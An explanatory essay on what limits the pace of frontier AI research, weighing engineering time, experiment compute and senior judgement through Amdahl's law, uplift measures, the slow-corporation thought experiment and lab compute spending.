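# What limits the pace of AI research: engineering time, compute or senior judgement

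## How AI research is done and what it means for one resource to limit it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their research is mostly a search for better ways to train large models. The search takes engineers' time, which they spend writing and fixing code and keeping the machines running. It also takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Finally, it takes research judgement, which researchers often call "taste", to decide what is worth trying, what a puzzling result means and when to risk an expensive training run on an idea. Senior people make the most important of these decisions.

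Which of these resources holds research back has become a practical question, because AI systems now do much of the engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The researchers interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, expected roughly this order of events. All of them thought that automation over the next five years would concentrate on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. This automation should speed research up a great deal if engineering time was what held it back, but much less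 if something else was.

### From an idea to a finished model

Frontier labs publish little about their daily work, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model built from scratch, gives enough detail to follow one idea through most of the research process.

The idea concerns how the layers stacked in a language model are arranged. A "mixture-of-experts" layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few of them, so the model can be very large while the computation per token stays small. The common design uses such layers throughout, with a moderate number of experts in each. Microsoft's alternative was to interleave layers of 512 experts, 8 of which process any given token, with ordinary layers that every token passes through in full.

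Choosing this idea over the others takes judgement and very little else. Coding it takes engineering time, often more than a one-sentence description of the idea would suggest, because a new layout changes how the software spreads the model across the chips and how the chips exchange data.

The next step is to run small tests. Microsoft AI trains each candidate design at several sizes, a series the team calls a scaling ladder, and compares the results with the same ladder for the current design. The lowest rung has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters (the adjustable numbers used to process a given token), and the highest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The team used the rungs from 12 to 30 layers for the layout question. These tests run on *experiment compute*, the computing power a lab uses to try out ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. Every rung in a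 test gets the same number of tokens per active parameter, and the compute needed for a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The 30-layer model has seven times the active parameters of the 12-layer one, so it takes about fifty times as much compute to train.

Debugging takes both engineering and judgement. A disappointing number can come from a bad idea, a bug or a flaw in the test itself. One standard coding test, for example, mixes two conventions for marking the end of a line, and such small inconsistencies can affect how a model responds. The Microsoft team also found that the best method for spreading tokens evenly across the experts could depend on whether the software dropped tokens when an expert was full. A researcher who didn't know this could run a clean experiment and draw the wrong conclusion.

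An idea that survives goes on to larger tests, because the benefit of a change often shrinks as models grow. To track this, the team fits a curve to the results of the current design, the baseline:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error on text it has not seen, C is the cost of training, and A, α and E are constants that the fit supplies. E is the error that would remain however much one spent. If a new design reaches error L′ at cost C′, its *efficiency gain* is

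EG = (cost at which the baseline would reach L′) / C′

A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to do as well. The team repeats the measurement at several budgets and looks for gains that persist.

These figures alone don't settle which layout to use. When the team measured compute in arithmetic operations, the better version of the common layout came out slightly ahead of the alternating one, with a gain of 1.03. When they measured training time on Microsoft's own chips and software, the same version scored 0.82. Microsoft AI normally prefers to count operations, because established designs have had years of tuning that gives them an unfair advantage in timed comparisons. The team kept the alternating layout, which required someone to judge that training time mattered more in this case.

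An accepted change joins the baseline, and the next idea has to beat the new baseline. Combining changes is also engineering work, and it requires knowledge of the whole system. For example, the final model differs slightly from the top rung of its ladder because the software that moves data between the chips can only handle blocks whose size is a multiple of 512.

The last step is the final run, which for this model used 30 trillion tokens on about 8,000 chips, with another 3.55 trillion tokens in a follow-up phase. The computing power used in the final run is called *training compute*. By the same rule of thumb as before, the main phase used roughly 800 to 1,500 times as much compute as a single 30-layer test at the team's usual settings for architecture experiments. Deciding to commit that much is a matter of judgement, and a mistake at this point is very expensive. The run also needs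 engineers. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, lists monitoring runs for trouble, recovering failing runs and keeping large clusters in use. The full list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, so the sequence above is a simplification. It also leaves out the later stages of training, which have their own experiments. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds.

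### Algorithmic progress and overall progress

*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in methods, data and code that yield a better model from the same training compute. Epoch AI, which prefers the term "software progress", measures it by how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. This is the same measure as Microsoft's efficiency gain, but applied to a whole field's output over a year instead of to one change. In an essay, the group gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Nine changes that each improved efficiency 1.3-fold would together produce about a tenfold gain if they all held up at full scale and multiplied without loss, which they generally won't.

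The interval is so wide because labs rarely disclose how much compute they use, and there are few models to compare. It is also somewhat unclear what the number measures, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and some improvements help larger models more. Epoch AI discusses an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. The usual measures would therefore show algorithmic progress even if labs scaled up their training runs without inventing anything.

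*Overall progress* is the rate at which models improve from algorithmic progress and growing training compute together. Researchers often multiply the two into a single quantity, "effective compute": training compute times the efficiency gain. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and so it makes sense to ask what share of the total each contributes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at about two thirds for algorithms and one third for training compute in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay of April 2026. The split is his rough judgement, but it gives a usable rule. If algorithmic progress goes *a* times as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old pace, then

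overall speed-up = (2/3) · a + 1/3

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress makes overall progress about 1.67 times as fast. Algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the speed of overall progress.

This difference affects how to interpret any claim about acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is based on overall progress. Capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute. A lab could therefore double its algorithmic progress without meeting the threshold.

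Engineering speed affects overall progress even less directly. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic by then helped as much as having everyone do their engineering 1.6 times faster, but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside experiment compute, and algorithmic progress is only part of overall progress. These figures date from early April 2026 and describe weaker models than the labs have now, but the same reasons apply to any engineering speed-up.

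### Two senses of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is a resource whose shortage holds back progress even when other resources grow. This definition covers two different claims, and when people argue about AI research, they often mean one while their opponents think they mean the other.

Take an imaginary lab in which one idea needs 100 days from proposal to verdict. Engineers spend 50 of them on coding and debugging. The experiments run for 30. For the remaining 20, the work waits for senior researchers to choose, interpret and decide. Suppose the lab can make one of these stages 10% faster:

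| Stage made 10% faster | Days per idea | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 95.5 | 4.8% |
| Experiments | 97.3 | 2.8% |
| Senior decisions | 98.2 | 1.9% |

Engineering is the *marginal limit*, meaning that a little more of it would now add more progress than a little more of any other resource. A manager with a small sum to spend should spend it on engineering.

If engineering becomes instantaneous, the experiments still take 30 days and the decisions 20, so an idea takes 50 days and the lab moves twice as fast. This is a *ceiling*, the greatest speed-up possible from increasing one resource without limit while the others stay fixed. Compute does the most to set it, because experiments take up 30 of the remaining 50 days. Engineering is therefore the bottleneck if the question is what the lab should buy next, but compute is the bottleneck if the question is what will limit the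 lab once engineering takes no time. The marginal limit also changes as engineering gets faster. With engineers ten times as fast, an idea takes 55 days, only 5 of them spent on engineering, and an extra chip is worth far more than an extra programmer.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

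S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. As *s* grows without end, S approaches 1/(1 − p). If half the serial work becomes instantaneous, *p* is 0.5 and the whole goes at most twice as fast. With *s* at 10 the figure is already 1.82, so most of the possible gain arrives early. Training compute's share of overall progress works differently. It dilutes a speed-up in algorithmic progress but puts no ceiling on it: by the two-thirds rule, tenfold algorithmic progress would still mean sevenfold overall progress, because the two sources add up and neither has to wait for the other.

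Amdahl's law is exact only when the stages happen in sequence and speeding up one leaves the others unchanged. Neither condition holds in research labs, so the law can understate or overstate the speedup. Engineers with time to spare can rewrite experiments to need less compute, which also shortens the 30 days and raises the maximum speedup. But the example assumes that the chips can take on more experiments per month. If they already run day and night, engineers who produce testable ideas twice as fast mostly lengthen the queue. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual, because a team short of chips can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones, and chips are of little use until somebody has thought of a test to run. How far extra labour can replace missing compute is an empirical question, and a maximum speedup calculated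 from today's division of time is only a first guess.

### The dispute of January 2025

Much of the argument over these questions follows the same lines as an online exchange in January 2025 between Greenblatt and Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher. Ruthenis argued that AI research is limited by compute and senior judgement, not by the hours of ordinary engineers. He said that methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, so the valuable experiments are big, and only a few people can choose those well. He presumed that the labs' chips were all in use already, and said that a lab short of engineers could have hired more. He concluded that AI short of human-level generality might at most double the speed of research. Greenblatt replied that engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research, and that the labs would be delighted to have good engineers who cost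 almost nothing, work around the clock and run ten times as fast. He thought AI systems built by scaling up current methods could be as valuable to OpenAI's researchers as making them all work ten times faster.

The two numbers are forecasts of different things. Greenblatt's tenfold figure was for the labour that goes into research, not for overall progress. He said that scarce compute might keep algorithmic progress from speeding up nearly as much, though he thought this somewhat unlikely. When Greenblatt pointed out the distinction, Ruthenis accepted it but said that even the labour input would only about double, because senior researchers would think and exchange ideas no faster than before.

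They did agree on the two questions that divided them. The first was whether scaled-up versions of current methods could do most of the labs' software engineering with little human help. The second was whether cheap and very fast engineering would greatly increase the labour input to research. The agents that AISI describes have gone a long way towards settling the first question in Greenblatt's favour. The second is still open, and the answer depends on how much engineers' time is worth to a lab.

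## Engineering time, and why faster engineers differ from more engineers

*Research engineering* is the work that turns an idea into a result people can trust. It includes writing and debugging code, maintaining the training software, monitoring runs and making experiments more efficient. An engineer who makes a standard test run in 20% less time lets the lab run 25% more tests on the same chips, so some engineering work has the same effect as adding compute.

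AI tools speed up some of these tasks much more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) measures how AI coding tools affect both commits (the batches of changes that programmers save to a project) and finished releases. Agents that work alongside a programmer multiplied commits by 2.09 but releases by only 1.20. Amdahl's law gives the same gap if about 32% of the work behind a release gets faster. In that case, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by less than 50%. These figures describe software development in general. The gap may be smaller in research, because a lab can discard a failed experiment's code without polishing it for release.

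### Serial time

*Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must be done one after another, so a team can't finish sooner by splitting them up.

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. An engineer takes two days to reproduce the crash on a smaller setup, four to find the cause and one to write a fix. Testing the fix takes another three days, so the whole job takes ten. Nine more engineers might save only a day or two by checking several possible causes at once, because nobody can write the fix until the cause is found. If the one engineer worked ten times as fast, the first seven days of work would take 0.7 days. The test would still take three days because its length depends on the chips, so the whole job would take 3.7 days.

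*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could achieve human-level AI, makes the same point about money. A rich sponsor can pay for several teams if there are several approaches to try in parallel. Extra investment generally helps much less if each sub-problem has to wait for the one before. Slow tests also limit the speed of the whole project, however much the sponsor spends.

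Human judgement can be the serial part too. Liang (2026) models a task as a large number of small decisions. A fixed fraction of them are novel, meaning that nothing the AI agent has learned covers them, so people have to supply the judgement. Better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but as long as the fraction is above zero, that effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. This follows almost directly from the assumption that people handle everything novel, so the model can't show that the assumption holds in AI research. It does show that the amount of human effort needed depends heavily on whether AI systems learn to make the novel decisions as well.

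### Four meanings of "uplift"

When a lab reports that AI has made its staff several times as productive, it can mean quite different things. In the Redwood Research essay of April 2026, Greenblatt distinguishes four:

- *Serial uplift* is the factor X for which AI help is worth as much as everyone working X times faster at every activity, including meetings and thinking, with no AI.
- *Parallel uplift* is the factor X for which AI help is worth as much as having X times as many staff of the same quality, who know the company equally well, again with no AI.
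- The speed-up of current work is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is a percentage, for example of the lines of code.

One tool can score very differently on each. Imagine a lab whose engineers used to split a 40-hour week equally between code and everything else. They get an agent that makes coding five times faster, and each engineer now spends 10 hours a week on code and 30 on everything else. The code would have taken 50 hours by hand, so the whole week's work would take 80 hours without AI, and the speed-up of current work is 2.

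But 20 of those 50 hours of hand-coding went into extra charts and small conveniences that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If these are worth nothing, that leaves 30 hours of useful coding and 30 hours of other work, the same even mix as before. The engineer has then done 60 hours of the old work in 40, a serial uplift of 1.5.

The parallel uplift, the increase in staff that would produce the same gain, depends on how much output a bigger team adds. If output grows with the square root of team size, a common assumption, the lab would need 2.25 times as many staff to produce 1.5 times the output. The agent may have written 90% of the lines, but treating that as a 90% cut in the engineers' work would overstate the gain as tenfold.

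The ambiguity has caused trouble. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in spring 2026, reported a fourfold productivity uplift from a staff survey without making clear which kind of uplift this was. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He wrote that if he came to believe the serial uplift was 4, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from four years away to perhaps 1.3. Labs have had stronger models since then, but a survey that doesn't define uplift would be just as hard to interpret today.

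### Why not just hire more engineers?

In the January 2025 exchange, Ruthenis argued that labs must already have about as much ordinary engineering as they can use, because they have a great deal of money and competent engineers are available, yet they have not hired without limit.

The first premise is hardly in doubt. The second is true of competent programmers in general, but much less so of engineers who can work on frontier training systems. Ruthenis himself stressed that fitting a new method into a large training run requires knowledge of the whole software and hardware stack. Few people have that knowledge, and newcomers acquire it partly by taking up the time of colleagues who already do. A lab could therefore be short of good engineers and still be unable to hire many of them.

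The third premise is also true, but it doesn't support much. A firm stops hiring when the next person would add less than they cost. In AI research, that cost includes the person's salary, the chips for their experiments and the time colleagues spend coordinating with them. A lab that stops at 4,000 people has shown that one more isn't worth the full cost. It may still have plenty of uses for engineering at a hundredth of the price, such as making old experiments cheaper to run.

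The argument's main weakness is that it also treats engineering time as a matter of headcount. A lab can hire more engineers, but not ones who think ten times as fast. If it paid the engineer with the crashing run ten times as much, finding the cause would still take about four days. The AI engineers in Greenblatt's reply would be fast as well as cheap, and a lab could train one and then run many copies, adding or removing them as needed.

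Ruthenis also objected that AI engineers need chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments. Greenblatt replied with an estimate that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a then-current model, would cost roughly $400,000 a year if each was active a quarter of the time and otherwise waiting for experiments. That was comparable to one good salary, and salaries also use up money that could buy chips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't yet do the job, so the estimate showed only that running costs needn't rule the idea out.

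The hiring argument still holds as a claim about the marginal limit. Labs that could have hired more ordinary engineers and chose not to would probably gain little from AI that merely added a few more at the going rate. The argument provides almost no evidence about the ceiling. Ruthenis's other two reasons for doubt, scarce compute and scarce judgement, don't depend on hiring and need separate answers.

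### The slow corporation

No lab has been able to speed up its whole staff fiftyfold to see what happens. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction and ask how badly a lab would do if its staff were much slower. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
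| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a frontier lab | A frontier lab that has hired fast | World's best |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The 50 years represent the work that AI researchers 50 times as fast as people would do in one calendar year. All three companies have the same total compute, so only the labour differs. AutomatedCorp isn't allowed to use its 50 years for, say, a five-year training run, because faster researchers wouldn't make real chips any faster.

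Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. Because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they expect AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely held back but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at roughly the speed and number of today's researchers.

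The guess already allows for a serious shortage of compute. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff. The essay treats the smaller staff as roughly a threefold loss, because smaller teams waste less effort. Together, the two cuts leave SlowCorp with about 150 times less labour, but the guess is that it makes only ten times less progress.

Several objections concern the symmetry between the two steps. People need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. Staff quality also changes unevenly, because SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains a huge number of people who are only as good as NormalCorp's best. If a handful of excellent researchers matter most, SlowCorp's loss has a larger effect than AutomatedCorp's gain.

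A more serious objection comes from economics. A sensible lab balances its spending so that the next dollar helps equally whether it buys staff or chips. Cutting one input far below that balance hurts more than raising it far above the balance helps. A farm with a hundred times less water would lose most of its wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land wouldn't help much. The essay answers that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom. Research continued throughout, so there can't be a narrow range of inputs outside which one of them becomes useless.

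The essay's first answer is weaker than it looks, because the growth was gradual and experiments grew along with it. If progress depends on experiments near the size of the best current models, the number a lab can run has grown far less than ten-million-fold. The essay's second answer is better. Labs can't buy faster employees, so no manager ever set the speed of human thought to balance the supply of chips. But managers did choose how many chips to buy for the staff they had, so some balance may exist.

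SlowCorp would also struggle at first because nobody has methods suited to its ratio of chips to staff. It would have 500 million chips for its one week, or 625,000 for each employee. A field that had always had slow researchers would long ago have automated the tuning of experiments and learned to spread training over far more chips. The loss of pace at SlowCorp therefore looks worse than it would be after years of adjustment, which makes it a poor guide to how much pace AutomatedCorp would gain.

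Finally, a critic might hold that labs already get nearly all they can from their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have the same computers. The same argument could persuade the aliens that speeding up to human speed would gain them little, though people think it would help a lot. This answers a critic who relies on general intuitions about diminishing returns, but not one who has measured what happens when a lab's labour changes and its compute doesn't. Without such measurements, the thought experiment makes a large gain plausible, but the figures of ten and twenty remain guesses.

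### The penalty for working in parallel

Two researchers working separately may try the same idea, and two who work together have to spend time keeping each other informed. Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes". Fred Brooks made a related point about programmers in the 1970s, when he warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. Models of AI progress usually represent the whole effect with an exponent:

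effective labour = N^λ

N is the factor by which the number of staff grows, and λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. There is no penalty when λ is 1, and extra people add nothing when it is 0. Raising everyone's speed avoids this penalty because no new people need coordinating. The table gives the serial speed-up that would have the same effect as a larger staff.

| Staff multiplied by | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
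|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 15.5 |

Forecasters usually choose a value between 0.4 and 0.7. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses about 0.5 by default, which is why the earlier example took the square root. The slow-corporation essay effectively uses 0.7 for the step from 800 people to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, on the view that the penalty gets harsher as an organisation grows. The fivefold and fiftyfold increases in staff then have almost the same effect, a gain of a little over threefold each.

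There is little evidence for any particular exponent. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates for research in general because they varied too much to judge the size of the effect. We can learn little from this about AI agents, which can share notes and code far more easily than people can.

The choice of λ still matters a good deal. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering this exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model delayed full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings and by two years under its aggressive ones. The model's dates are now outdated, but this sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any forecast published without its value of λ.

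### A limit on how many researchers can help at once

An exponent above zero implies that enough people can achieve any speed. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would work a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. One of his examples is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

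His alternative is to give research a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work and put the results back together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. In simplified form,

effective research = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers the tools can coordinate)

If a lab has a million AI researchers but its tools can coordinate only ten thousand, adding another million won't speed up its research. Better tools would help, but developing them is also research, so it faces the same limit.

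This changes the usual argument for runaway progress. That argument starts from a feedback loop in which better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find as the field advances. Economists therefore ask whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it. If it has, the standard model says that the loop will accelerate once AI does the research. Trammell accepts this as a necessary condition but says it is no longer sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how fast coordination improves:

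- If coordination tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result stands and progress runs away.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still runs away, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

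He gives two reasons to think that AI research has such a limit. The first is that experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is that a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Today's AI agents are poor at avoiding repeated work, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

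Trammell himself says it is unclear how much this limit will matter. He thinks coordination has historically kept up well enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more. AI agents can also start with identical knowledge and read each other's logs, which might raise the limit a lot at once, and developers may learn to make the copies more varied. The limit concerns the number of researchers, so it constrains AI systems less if they individually think faster or have better judgement. Such systems would shorten the human part of the serial work, like the faster engineer with the crashing run.

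Faster engineers wouldn't shorten the three days that the test takes on the chips, which could matter a lot for the most extreme forecasts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the curve of progress can approach a vertical line only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That time can't shrink so far if each trip includes an experiment of some minimum length, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

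An experiment could help settle how tight the limit is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work, and better coordination tools should raise that size. The fixed period is meant to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas running out.

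Coordination is only one possible limit on fast engineers. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts what happens before and after AI can do all of a lab's coding, treats coding and research judgement as separate skills. In its simulations, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less once coding takes little effort, because the project runs short of compute for experiments.

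## Compute for experiments

A lab can use experiment compute to test more ideas on small models, try a few ideas close to full size, or get results sooner. These uses compete for the same chips. On Microsoft AI's scaling ladder, the largest model takes roughly 9,500 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so skipping one test at the largest size frees enough compute for thousands at the smallest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well small tests predict large ones.

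### How far more chips shorten the wait

An experiment waits in a queue and then takes time to run. Enough extra chips can eliminate the wait, but they shorten the run much less because of the serial depth that Trammell describes. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the next step can't begin until the software has adjusted the model's parameters.

A lab can give extra chips a bigger batch to work on. Each step then improves the model more, and the run needs fewer steps, but the benefit fades as batches grow. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule of thumb for this in 2018:

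steps needed = S · (1 + B*/B)

B is the batch size, and S is the number of steps the run would need even with enormous batches. B* is the "critical" batch size, at which the run needs 2S steps. Suppose a run at the critical size takes 100 days. With four times as many chips and a batch four times as large, it needs 1.25S steps and takes 62.5 days, but uses 2.5 times as much compute. Increasing the batch size could not bring the run below 50 days, however many chips the lab used. Labs can also split a single step across more chips, though the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

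Reinforcement learning has its own delays because the model must finish an attempt before training can reinforce it, and it writes one token at a time. At 70 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 24 minutes, however many chips the lab owns. Five hundred rounds of such attempts take more than eight days unless the software starts new rounds before the slowest attempts finish.

Final training runs take the longest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that serve as the usual unit of AI computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these long runs as one of the two main obstacles to runaway progress from better software alone. The other is that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once.

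### How labs divide their compute

The most complete breakdown of a frontier lab's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI pieced it together from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Only about $500 million of the research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so, around two thirds of all compute spending, went to experiments of every size, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on) and models that OpenAI never released.

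These figures are rough. The documents included projections for the last months of the year, and they probably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over two years.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Epoch AI relies on press reports for Anthropic's costs and profit margin.

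| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Unknown | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Not estimated |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Not estimated |

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from a guess about one video model. All the shares are of money spent. Final runs would make up a larger share of the arithmetic performed, because experimental jobs fail, wait for one another and stop for debugging while the lab keeps paying for the chips.

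Experiments seem to have become more important since 2024. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 overall, as projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

The public figures for 2026 are totals that don't separate experiments from other uses. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute this year, according to Epoch AI, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months. The older split between research and serving users may no longer hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of the same months of 2025, while the compute expense was less than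 four times as large. Unless Anthropic has become far more efficient at serving users, that work now takes a bigger share of its chips.

OpenAI could have made its final training runs several times larger with the compute it spent on experiments. Its decision not to is good evidence that experiments are worth a lot to a lab, but weaker evidence about whether the next dollar should go to chips or engineers, because OpenAI was choosing between two uses of chips.

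### Busy chips

Ruthenis argued that the labs had no chips to spare, citing OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group that had struggled to get the compute it wanted. He was probably right, but this doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck. Chips are expensive, so a sensible lab keeps them busy whatever else it is short of. It also keeps its engineers busy, which doesn't prove that engineering is the bottleneck either.

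A hypothetical lab can build ten ideas a month and has just enough chips to test ten. The ideas are worth anything from 0 to 10 points, spread evenly, so a month of testing yields 50 points on average. Doubling the chips would not help, because the lab has no more ideas ready to test. If its engineers worked twice as fast, they could build twenty ideas and give each a tiny pilot run that uses almost no compute. If the pilots identified the best ten perfectly, the full tests would yield about 75 points, a gain of about 50% on the same chips. Engineering is therefore the marginal limit for this lab, even though all its chips are already in use.

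When the chips are fully used, compute limits how much the lab can gain from faster engineering. With infinitely fast engineers and perfect pilots, this lab would fill its ten places with ideas worth 10 points each and get 100 points, twice what it had before. To get more, it would need more chips or tests that use less compute. If the pilots are useless, faster engineers add nothing.

A busy chip may also run far below its peak capacity. Denain and Wu assume that the main training runs at the two Chinese companies used 15% to 35% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and experiments generally use a smaller share than final runs. Some of that loss is unavoidable because chips have to fetch data and wait for each other, but engineers can work to reduce the rest.

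### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Ruthenis's doubts about small experiments are a better argument for compute. He cited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who credits nearly all progress to running big experiments quickly. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Some methods can't be tested on small models. A model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, would almost never reach the right answer to a hard problem, so reinforcement learning on its reasoning would have almost no correct answers to reward. The same kind of training worked very well on models of GPT-4's class, but a lab that had tried it only on small models would have dropped it.

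Another participant in the exchange objected that studies comparing old and new algorithms find the new ones ahead at both small and large sizes. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the studies mostly compare methods that the field went on to adopt. They leave out the ideas Ruthenis was worried about, which did well in small tests and then failed.

The most detailed work on the question is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. They trained older and newer designs with between 10^13 and 10^18 arithmetic operations and fitted curves to the results. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI notes that if the curves hold up to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000-fold.

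Most of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which is named after a 2022 model and changed the ratio of training text to parameters for a given amount of compute. Both changes helped larger models more. The other improvements the team examined helped about equally at every model size and together added little.

This is a problem for a lab that hopes to speed up by having AI engineers collect hundreds of small gains, but less of a problem for small experiments. The Transformer was well ahead at 10^15 operations, a run that takes an H100 a few seconds at 30% of its peak speed. A single test of that size would have been enough to pick the right design, but it would have underestimated the eventual advantage by a factor of thousands. A series of small tests at increasing sizes would have shown the advantage growing.

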